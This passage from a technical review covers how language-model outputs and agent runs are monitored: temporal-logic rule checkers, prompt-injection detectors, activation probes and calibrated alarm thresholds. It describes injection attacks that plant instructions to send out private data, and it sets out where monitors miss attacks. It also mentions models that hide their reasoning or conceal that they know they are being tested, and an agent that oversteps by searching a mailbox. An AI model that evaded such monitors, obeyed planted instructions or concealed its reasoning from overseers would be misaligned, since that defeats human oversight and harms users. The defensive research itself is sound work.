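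Labelling errors also affect rules that don't involve order. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, check a model's answers against rules that experts write in an "if … then" form without temporal operators. Each basic fact comes with an English description. One rule, from Singapore's rail regulations, is

InRailway(x) → ¬ChewGum(x).

A language model reads the text and labels each fact for each person as true, false or unknown. Software then applies the rules and looks for contradictions. If it derives something new, it queries the original model about it. For instance, if the original model has answered that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, multiplying both numbers by ten implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. If the model answers "no" when queried about this, it has contradicted itself.

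The researchers spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 rail regulations and tested 13 models on 304 scenarios. Adding RvLLM raised recall, the share of violations caught, by 16 to 50 percentage points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, recall rose from 37% to 87% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 17%. False alarms increased for six of the 13 models, mainly because of labelling errors. The combined system raised an alarm if either the model or RvLLM found a violation, so adding RvLLM could not lower either rate. Only 24 of the scenarios contained no violation, which is too few to measure the false-alarm rate well.

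In a test on 100 number comparisons, RvLLM missed only four wrong answers across all the models it could process. But with Qwen 2.5 14B, seven of its ten alarms were false, and Qwen 2.5 7B failed to label the facts for any question. On school math problems on inequalities, where the experts' three specifications covered only some kinds of error, RvLLM caught at most 52% of a model's wrong solutions.

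### When the log leaves out what the rule needs

A monitor can also fail because nobody recorded the relevant event. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information outside. They used a first-order logic that also handles time limits, and labelled the actions by searching tool names for keywords.

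Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The rules raised an alarm on 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and on 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 runs were successful attacks and the rest were harmless, the rules would raise about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones.

The logic was not the problem. On another benchmark, STAC, four monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks. But the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so every risky action broke a rule, and checking actions against a simple list of risky ones would have produced the same results. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs.

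In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful action, typically one action earlier. In 18%, the first alarm came at that action, and in 30% there was no alarm.

Some of the keyword labels were wrong. The search used "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it mislabeled unrelated tools whose names contained those letters. It also labeled some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%, without any change to the rules.

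### One specification for scoring, blocking and training

An agent's tool calls are easier to label than prose, because software already records the name, inputs and result of each call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write first-order temporal rules directly about these records and use the same rules to score, block and train agents. The score for a finished run is

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules).

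The rules cover six aspects of a run, and those about the order of calls have the highest weights. If a task had one rule for each aspect, the weights would total 14.5. Breaking only the rule on overall order, which has a weight of 4, would give a score of 0.72.

AgentLTL adds each proposed call to the prefix before the call runs, and blocks the call if the extended prefix would permanently violate a rule. It can check "eventually" rules only at the end of the run. In the "block and warn" setting, the agent gets a warning, and the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft block" doesn't allow this exception and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

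Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting, on multi-step procedures built from simple arithmetic tools:

| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Block and warn | Soft block | Correct answers, no blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% |
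| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85. Soft blocking left the average at 0.75. A monitor can prevent a wrong call but can't make the agent produce a missing one, and ending a run early prevents any remaining required calls.

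The rules may also be too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these failures to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once instead of one after another. But they generated the rules for each task from a single reference run, so a different order that gives the right answer would still lower the score.

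Another rule in AgentLTL requires every file name, identifier and number in an answer to have appeared in a tool's output. On questions about public code repositories, the two larger of the three models tested gave correct answers that broke this rule in 45% to 59% of runs, apparently because they answered from memory. A refusal passes because it contains none of these items to check.

A system can replace a forbidden call as well as block it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines temporal rules with the solver-based decoding methods described earlier. If an agent starts to generate a call that breaks a rule, the paper's system, Agent-C, backtracks and generates one that obeys it. In tests on retail and airline customer service, every run followed the rules, and the agents completed more tasks than unrestricted agents did.

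Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the compliance score as half of the reward. The other half came from correct answers and similarity to the reference run, so the results don't isolate the effect of the temporal rules. On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers from 8% to 46%. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 51 to 9. The trained model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

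## Which signals show that an output is going off task?

Some requirements, such as a formal tone, have no exact test, so a monitor has to compute a drift score from evidence that tends to accompany a violation. That evidence can come from the model's token probabilities, its internal activations, a second model's evaluation of the text, or the sequence of an agent's actions.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each token passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers for that token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers.

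| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | the model's probabilities, which a hosted service may withhold | almost none | during generation |
| Activations | the model's weights, or software that exposes its internal numbers | a probe, and sometimes another pass over the text | before, during or after generation |
| Second model's judgement | the text and the requirement | one model call per check | during or after generation |
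| Actions | a log of tool calls, or control of the running agent | anything from a small classifier to a second run of the agent | before each action or after the run |

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that methods that read activations can't be used with hosted and third-party models. A business that rents its model from a provider can use the signals in the last two rows of the table, but it can use activations only if the provider exposes them or monitors them itself.

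### Hesitation and outside judgement

Token probabilities are the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them. A common measure of a token's surprise is −log p, where p is the token's probability. In the earlier example "So long and thanks for", this is 0.82 for "all" (p = 0.44) and 2.53 for "that" (p = 0.08). A series of surprising tokens suggests that the model's predictions are uncertain.

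Uncertainty is different from breaking a requirement. A model may assign similar probabilities to "am" and "morning" when either would suit the user. It may also generate "the provider with the orange vans" without uncertainty, even when the phrase breaks a requirement, because the phrase is ordinary English and the context makes clear which company it describes.

A second model can check, without special training, whether an output meets a requirement stated in plain words. Two systems apply this to agents. AlignmentCheck audits an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that its goal has changed, and Task Shield verifies that each instruction and tool call contributes to what the user asked for.

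Frequent checks take a lot of computation. If a judge rereads a 1,000-token reply from the start after every 50 tokens, it makes 20 checks and reads 10,500 tokens in total, unless its software can reuse earlier computation. Judges also make mistakes. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites a benchmark called ATBench, on which the best models reached an F1 of only 76.7% when judging whether a complete agent run was safe.

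### Has the model picked up another instruction?

Some detectors look for drift before the model has written anything. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a sentence telling the model to email a private file to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use "task drift" for any departure from the user's instructions that outside text causes, even a harmless one. Their detector, TaskTracker, works as follows:

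1. The software gives the model the user's task alone, in a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out.
2. It records the hidden state of the last input token, before the model generates anything.
3. It does the same with the task and the outside text together.
4. It subtracts the first hidden state from the second, and a probe classifies the difference as clean or suspicious.

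The difference, which the researchers call an activation delta, is

Δ = h(task and outside text) − h(task alone).

The subtraction gives the probe a reference point, so nobody has to list the permitted tasks in advance.

The researchers trained probes on Wikipedia paragraphs, some with planted requests such as trivia questions. They then tested the probes on types of attack that were not in the training data, including malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.99 on each of six open models.

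A probe could achieve this by detecting any abrupt change of topic, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried planted questions on the same topic as the paragraph. In the clean versions, the same questions appeared as natural prose, such as "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France? The answer is Paris". On the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B, a probe on an early layer did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58, but probes on the later layers scored about 0.99 or higher. Activations in the later layers evidently differ depending on whether a question is addressed to the model or is just part of the text.

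The scores were lower on a private set of about 13,000 examples with longer documents, more languages and subtler attacks. TaskTracker's AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier whose training data resembled the test set. Retraining on similar data raised TaskTracker's score to 0.989.

TaskTracker's scores were about as high when the model ignored the planted instruction as when it followed it. A high score therefore shows that the model has detected an extra instruction, but not that its output will drift. This may be enough for security, since a document that contains instructions for the model is suspicious even if the model ignores them. But for someone monitoring the output, flagging a faultless summary of a poisoned page would be a false alarm. TaskTracker also can't detect drift unrelated to outside text, such as when a coding agent gradually stops including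 a required comment.

Later work tries to fix the first of these problems. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe BASIS, a system whose probes separate attacks the model would resist from those that would succeed. They also cite a warning from another study that near-perfect probe scores can come from incidental differences between the clean and attacked examples.

MELON checks the agent's actions for signs of planted instructions. It runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent still emails the file to the stranger, the instruction probably came from the web page, because the second run did not include the user's request. MELON doesn't need access to activations, but it requires control of the running agent and roughly doubles the computation.

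### Scoring a finished reply

Detectors that run after the reply is complete can take into account what the model actually did. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELCD, a detector that scores a finished reply before the user receives it. It looks for replies that break a rule in the system prompt because the user asked for something incompatible, such as plain prose when the system prompt requires JSON, a structured data format.

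ELCD starts by joining two lists of numbers from the model's final layer:

v = [h_last ; (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n].

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states of the reply's n tokens, and h_last is the last of them. The average reflects the reply as a whole, while the last state may reveal a violation that occurs only near the end. A small neural network turns v into two numbers, a and b, which give the score:

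E(v) = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ).

Ma and colleagues call this score the energy. If a = 3 and b = 2, the energy is −3.31. If both are 0, it is −0.69. A reply with higher energy is more likely to be a violation, and the system flags it if the energy exceeds a threshold. In training, most compliant replies scored between −6 and −3, and most violations scored between −2 and 2.

To produce this separation, training compares pairs of one compliant and one violating reply. The penalty for each pair is

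max(0, 1 + E(compliant) − E(violating)).

The training penalty is zero if the violation's energy is at least 1 higher than the compliant reply's. With energies of −3.31 for the compliant reply and −0.69 for the violation, there is no penalty. If the violation's energy were −3 instead, the penalty would be 0.69, and training would adjust the network, but not the language model, to widen the gap between the two energies.

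The training data covered eight types of rule, including language, word count, capital letters and the use of digits. Ma and colleagues tested ELCD on held-out examples of these types and on three new types of task: identifying a language, translating and extracting verbs. They compared it with two detectors that use only the prompt and with three other methods. The first of these three uses a language model as a judge, the second measures the probability of a known answer, and the third tracks the model's attention to its instructions.

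This table gives the false-alarm rate when each detector catches 95% of violations:

| Model | ELCD, familiar types | Best other method | ELCD, new types | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.70% | 87.20% | 18.10% | 73.79% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 35.11% | 90.04% | 45.00% | 71.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67% | 90.54% | 16.59% | 74.12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.45% | 92.39% | 12.89% | 90.85% |
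| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.27% | 56.14% | 10.27% | 30.31% |

A detector that assigned scores at random would have a false-alarm rate of 95% at this recall, so most of the other methods were of little use here. But they were not designed for this task. The prompt detectors look for malicious instructions, and a request for an answer in French isn't malicious. ELCD was trained on this kind of conflict, which gave it an advantage.

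On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the false-alarm rate was 6% with both parts of v, compared with 27% with only the average and 34% with only the last token.

The best false-alarm rate, 2.67% on Mistral-7B, would be low enough for many uses. If 50 of 1,000 replies broke a rule, ELCD would catch about 48 of them and raise about 25 false alarms. At the 16.59% rate for new types of rule, it would catch the same 48 but raise about 158 false alarms.

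The data may also make the familiar types too easy to detect. The examples meant to be normal have no user message, while the conflict examples have one that contradicts the system prompt. ELCD uses only the hidden states of the reply, but those depend on everything before it, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that a conflict exists. A stricter test would use only conversations with a conflict and compare the replies that followed the system prompt with those that didn't.

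### What does ELCD add if a program can already check the rule?

Ma and colleagues labelled their training data with a program that checks the rules, for instance by counting words or looking for digits, and they checked a random sample of the labels by hand. Once deployed, ELCD doesn't use this program. But anyone who has such a program could run it on the replies instead. Its results would always match the labels, whereas ELCD's sometimes don't. It would also work on hosted models, and it could stop a reply at the first forbidden digit instead of waiting for the end.

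ELCD could still save the work of writing a new program for each rule. The system prompt states the rule in ordinary language, and the model's hidden states carry some trace of whether the reply obeyed it. This avoids the errors that come from translating a rule into a formal specification. The results on new types of task give this idea some support, but false-alarm rates of 10% to 45% are high when a short program could check the rule instead.

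A detector trained on rules a program can check might also work for tone, relevance and other requirements that no program can check. That would be more valuable, but the experiments don't test it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to complex policies about meaning or to longer conversations. A test would need people to label replies, for example as formal or informal, and would then run ELCD on those replies without further training.

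ELCD itself takes little compute. If the software running the model saves the hidden states during generation, the detector only has to average them and run its small network. Otherwise, the model must process the whole conversation again, which still takes less compute than generating another reply.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

A score for a whole output doesn't show which part to keep. If a monitor could identify the step that ruined a long piece of reasoning, the system could go back to that point instead of starting again. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can find that step in difficult maths problems, using the open model Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

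They first had to define the failing step. From many points in each incorrect attempt, they had the model continue several times, usually 8 or 16, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Suppose the shares at steps 0 to 5 are

0.50, 0.63, 0.25, 0.38, 0, 0.

The dip at step 2 is not fatal, because the share rises again at step 3. The researchers therefore look at the highest share from each step onwards:

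0.63, 0.63, 0.38, 0.38, 0, 0.

The failing step is the first at which this number is 0.1 or less, which is step 4 here. If the number is already that low at step 0, the problem is probably too hard for the model. If it never falls that low, the attempt was a near miss, and another try might well succeed.

A probe trained on the models' hidden states to predict whether the final answer is correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model went back to verify its work, reached 0.77 to 0.78, so access to the hidden states improved prediction only slightly.

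The probe was worst at catching the more serious failures. A wrong answer counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. With the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined and 80% of the attempts at problems too hard for the model, but only 47% of the near misses. A monitor based on this probe would overlook many of the cases in which backtracking would help most.

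To test whether probes could find the failing step, the researchers compared them with a rule that ignores the reasoning and always predicts the same relative position, such as three quarters of the way through (step 15 in an attempt whose steps run from 0 to 20). A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the actual failing step. On the 4B model, a probe trained for this task was right 46.3% of the time and the rule 46.9%. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule. Adding statistics about the next-token probabilities to this probe's input lowered its score to 40.5%.

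The hidden states may still contain information that these probes didn't extract. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training settings. The labels are also noisy, since each depends on only a few continuations, and in about half of the attempts the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues tested only one family of models and only maths, so the result doesn't rule out better localisation with other models or subjects.

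Generating continuations is a more direct way to find the failing step. In a simulation using continuations they had already generated, the researchers located this step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases, after examining about seven points per attempt. This figure overstates the method's accuracy because the same continuations were used to define which step was the failing one. The method is also hard to use on a live system, where nobody yet knows the answer to the problem. It would suit a task whose outputs a program can check, if the system has the time and compute to generate dozens of additional continuations.

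It is also unclear whether activations give a warning early enough to prevent an error. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026), a small preliminary study, reports a signal in one model's hidden states 57 tokens before the model settled on a wrong answer, but none in two other models. In the model with the signal, the detection rate fell from 100% with greedy decoding to 34% with sampling. Ruddell, who works for a company in this field, did not publish the formulas for the signal, so the result is difficult to check.

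### What the action log can show

A failure appears to be easier to locate when it leaves a trace in an agent's actions. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector, DriftNet, reads a log that records the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it used, the inputs and the result at each step. In one example, a banking agent looks up the fees for a loan. The result includes a fake policy requiring the agent to send the customer's details to an outside address for verification. At the next step, the agent adds that address as a beneficiary.

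DriftNet converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds four numbers describing whether the agent's inputs include email addresses or web links and whether these lie outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network reads the whole sequence, decides whether an attack succeeded, and gives every step one of four labels:

- benign
- injection point, where the planted instruction arrives
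- hijacked, where the agent acts on it
- failed injection, where the instruction arrives but the agent resists it

In the banking example, the fee lookup is the injection point and the next step is hijacked. TaskTracker doesn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, but DriftNet can because it also reads what the agent did next.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 simulated runs whose task templates were absent from training. It detected 763 of the 775 successful attacks (98.5%) and raised false alarms on 14 of the other 947 runs (1.5%). None of the false alarms occurred in the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack. For 98.7% of the successful attacks, DriftNet identified the exact step where the attack entered.

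Reading the steps in sequence greatly improved detection of attacks in which the agent complied for a step or two and then returned to its task. DriftNet, which reads them this way, caught 98.6% of these attacks, while a simpler classifier that used counts of outside recipients, suspicious keywords and similar features caught only 11%. The simpler classifier did catch 90% of the attacks in which every later action served the attacker.

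However, a single language model generated all the runs, and their invented settings give an unintended clue to the outcome. Each setting has its own user, company and contacts, and runs in the same setting tend to have the same outcome. A lookup table that uses only the setting would classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common outcome. DriftNet receives names and addresses as part of the text, so it may have learned some of these associations. The associations can't easily explain how it finds the exact step, because the setting is the same throughout a run.

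The runs were also short, at 3 to 11 steps, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. The detector gave 11 of the 12 attacks it missed a probability below 12%, so a slightly lower alarm threshold would hardly have helped. In 9 of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests that some of the misses were errors in the data.

DriftNet needs no access to the agent's model and has fewer than two million trained parameters, so it takes little compute to run. But it uses later steps to interpret earlier ones, and the researchers tested it only on complete logs. They suggest running it on a log as it grows, which would be necessary to stop an action in time. DriftNet also covers only planted instructions. The agent that searched a manager's mailbox while drafting a follow-up email had received no planted instruction, and DriftNet has no label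 for that kind of overstepping.

### Turning activations into words

Second-model judges and DriftNet both rely on what the model writes, including its stated reasoning. That evidence may be getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

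A probe usually detects only the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general tool that translates activations into ordinary text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second predicts the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate predictions, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

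In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A tool like this could, in principle, help detect drift that nobody anticipated, such as an agent that has started working towards another goal without mentioning it.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. A description can help the second model reconstruct an activation and still contain a false statement, so the researchers corroborated their audit findings with other methods. A live monitor would have little time for such checks. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

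## How is the alarm threshold set?

A drift score can trigger an alarm only after someone chooses a threshold. They usually aim to catch as many bad outputs as possible while flagging no more than a stated share of the acceptable ones, such as 5%. Statistical methods can find a threshold that meets this target if the labelled examples used to set it resemble the outputs the monitor will check later.

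### Why a 5% score doesn't mean 5% false alarms

Many monitors use a verifier, a model that estimates after each step how likely the run is to succeed. Raising an alarm whenever this estimate drops to 1% doesn't produce a false-alarm rate of 1%, even if the estimates are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. Suppose a verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and another 1,000 runs a 50% chance. If both estimates are right, 495 runs in the large group succeed and 500 in the small one. An alarm at 1% stops the whole large group, including 495 of the 995 successful runs, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%.

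Checking at every step can raise the false-alarm rate, because one bad score anywhere in an acceptable output triggers an alarm. The overall rate depends on how often the same outputs cross the threshold at different checks, as well as on the rate at each check. Suppose a monitor makes 50 checks, and 1% of acceptable outputs cross the threshold at each one. If the same outputs cross every time, the overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If the checks are independent, it is 39%, as calculated earlier, and if no output crosses more than once, it is 50%.

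Calibrating the threshold on the worst score from each whole acceptable output in the calibration set accounts for all the checks at once, no matter how the scores depend on one another. This works because a monitor with a fixed threshold flags an output exactly when its worst score crosses that threshold.

### Conformal risk control

Schirmer and colleagues choose their threshold this way. Their score measures safety, so the alarm goes off when it first falls below the threshold λ. To set λ, they use conformal risk control, a general method for choosing a threshold from labelled examples. It takes the largest λ for which

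(f + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of acceptable outputs in the calibration set and f is the number of them that λ would flag. With 99 acceptable outputs and a 5% target, f can be at most 4, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05.

Suppose the lowest score from each of the 99 outputs is sorted in ascending order, and the list begins 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.33. The threshold is then 0.31, since exactly four outputs have a lowest score below it. A new output with scores of 0.90, 0.74, 0.29 and 0.85 sets off the alarm at the third step, and the higher score at the fourth doesn't cancel it.

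The "+ 1" terms account for the new output. If it is acceptable and resembles the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score falls below 0.31 only if it takes one of the bottom five places, which has a probability of 5/100.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even for a threshold that flags nothing, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.05, so a 5% target needs at least 19 acceptable outputs. Bad outputs don't count towards this number, so weaker models need more labelled attempts. In Schirmer and colleagues' maths test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. At those rates, collecting 99 correct solutions would take about 110 labelled attempts from Claude and about 380 from Mistral.

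A monitor can meet its false-alarm target without being useful, since one that never raises an alarm meets every target. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that, with a 10% target, 25 of 48 versions of a monitor raised no alarm on any test run. The monitor sorts agent runs into a limited number of risk levels. Too many successful calibration runs had reached the highest level, so any threshold that met the target had to be above it.

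The same method can instead limit missed detections by using the bad outputs in the calibration set and choosing the smallest λ that keeps the share of them it misses within the target. This doesn't limit false alarms, which were frequent in the maths test when the target for missed detections was low. A single threshold can't guarantee both rates unless the score separates good and bad outputs well enough.

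### Average guarantees and stronger ones

The 5% guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and any particular set of 99 outputs may be unrepresentative. If the scores have no ties, a binomial calculation gives a true false-alarm rate above 5% for about 44% of sets of this size, and above 8% for about 9% of them.

A stronger guarantee requires the true rate to be within the target for nearly all calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues find a suitable threshold by calculating how often a true rate of 5% would produce only a few flagged outputs by luck. With 99 acceptable outputs, at most one would be flagged in 3.9% of calibration sets, and at most two in 12%. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of an unlucky set can therefore use a threshold that flags one of the 99, but not one that flags two.

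| Guarantee for a 5% target | Outputs the threshold may flag, out of 99 | Fewest acceptable outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on average | 4 | 19 |
| Holds for 90% of calibration sets | 1 | 45 |
| Holds for 99% of calibration sets | 0 | 90 |

Schirmer and colleagues also test a high-probability version, which uses a different statistical bound. They recommend it when exceeding the target would have serious consequences and there are enough labelled examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that minimum sample sizes of this kind predate language-model monitoring.

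### E-valuator: evidence that accumulates

A fixed threshold on the score treats one terrible step and ten mediocre ones very differently, although both may be signs of failure. Sadhuka and colleagues' method, e-valuator, combines the evidence from all the steps so far. After step t, it computes the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = (probability of scores 1 to t in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run).

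The ratio starts at 1 and rises when the scores are more typical of failing runs. In the basic version, the alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. For a target of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose a verifier rates each step "good" or "poor", independently of the other steps. It rates 20% of steps as poor in successful runs and 60% in failing ones. Each poor rating multiplies the likelihood ratio of failure to success by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each good rating multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

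| Step | Rating | Multiply by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | poor | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | good | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | poor | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | poor | 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | poor | 3 | 40.5 |

The ratio passes 20 at step 5, so the monitor raises an alarm there.

An alarm threshold of 20 causes false alarms on at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last and however often the monitor checks. To see why, treat the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the run will fail. On successful runs, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair and the gambler's average holding stays at $1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. If more than 5% of successful runs reached $20, they alone would raise the average above 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound is known as Ville's inequality.

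The argument doesn't require independent steps. Given the scores so far, the average multiplier on a successful run is

Σ p_success(s) × (p_fail(s) / p_success(s)) = Σ p_fail(s) = 1,

where s runs over the possible next scores and both probabilities take the earlier scores into account.

Among methods with this guarantee, the likelihood ratio grows fastest on failing runs, measured by its average logarithm. In the example, the ratio still takes about nine steps on average to reach 20 on a failing run, so many short runs would end before the evidence was strong enough.

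### What happens when the probabilities are estimates

Nobody knows the exact probabilities of the scores in failing and successful runs. E-valuator estimates the ratio by training a small classifier for each step, which predicts the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If π is the overall share of successful runs, the estimated ratio is

((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π)).

With π = 0.6 and g = 0.05, the ratio is 19 × 1.5 = 28.5, which is above the threshold of 20, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the correct value of g were 0.10, the ratio would be 13.5, and the alarm would be premature. With g set too low, the game may no longer be fair, so a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

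Sadhuka and colleagues therefore split the calibration data in two. They train the classifiers on one half. On the other half, they find the highest ratio that each successful run reaches and apply the high-probability rule described above to set a new threshold. This restores the guarantee even if the ratios are inaccurate, although poor estimates still reduce recall. The split also requires more data. With the settings in their experiments, a 5% target requires at least 116 successful runs in the second half alone.

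They tested e-valuator on six sets of maths and question-answering problems. It kept the false-alarm rate within every target they tried. A variant that relied on 1/α, with a randomly lowered threshold at the last step, exceeded its target on four of the six. The paper gives exact figures for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a target of 40%:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
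|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Few users would tolerate a false-alarm rate of 40%. The last two rows are hard to compare because the calibrated threshold on the verifier's score produced less than a third of the permitted false alarms, so part of e-valuator's advantage in recall may come from raising more alarms.

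### Is the simpler threshold good enough?

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors that received the same scores. Two put a single threshold on the score, one with the average guarantee and one with the high-probability guarantee. The other two were e-valuator with the 1/α threshold and e-valuator with the calibrated threshold.

On maths problems, the score came from a verifier trained to judge individual reasoning steps. Only e-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded its target false-alarm rate, on Mistral-7B at targets of 5% and 10%. It also had the highest recall at low targets, but its extra false alarms make that a poor comparison. The calibrated e-valuator and the high-probability threshold had similar recall. Both single-threshold monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution, while the e-valuator versions raised theirs much later.

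The delay figures include only the bad outputs that each monitor caught. Some failures may become visible only near the end of the output, so a monitor that catches more of these late failures will have a longer average delay even if it catches the obvious ones just as early.

The monitors were also tested on two collections of harmful content. One contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The other, FineHarm, contains single replies, scored by a classifier trained on FineHarm data to judge unfinished text. All four monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets on both. Recall was close to 100% on FineHarm but never reached 80% on the conversations. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest recall on the conversations and the single thresholds had the highest on FineHarm, so the choice of verifier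 seems to matter more than the choice between these methods.

An experiment by Schirmer and colleagues on Mistral's maths solutions supports this. They replaced the trained verifier's score with the lowest token probability in each step. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, recall fell from above 90% to around 50%. Flagging 30% of outputs at random would give a recall of 30%, so token probabilities contained some information, but much less than the verifier's scores.

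These results are less favourable to e-valuator than those on HotpotQA, where a calibrated threshold on the score caught less than half as many failures as e-valuator did. The two studies used different verifiers, and Sadhuka and colleagues' were fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. Combining evidence over several steps may help more when each score is unreliable. With a strong verifier, a single threshold is easier to set up because it needs no classifier for each step.

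### When deployment differs from calibration

These calibrated guarantees all assume that new outputs resemble the calibration set. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new output in among the old ones would make no statistical difference. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons why exchangeability may not hold in practice. Users adapt to earlier replies, the documents that a system searches change, tools create feedback loops, and providers update their models. Thresholds also often fail to transfer to a new kind of task. Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers one run at a time, so each time an agent retries a task, there is another chance that the monitor will stop a good run.

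The calibration set must also be labeled correctly. If the people or models that label it accept faulty outputs, the guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off for outputs like the ones they accepted, including the faulty ones.

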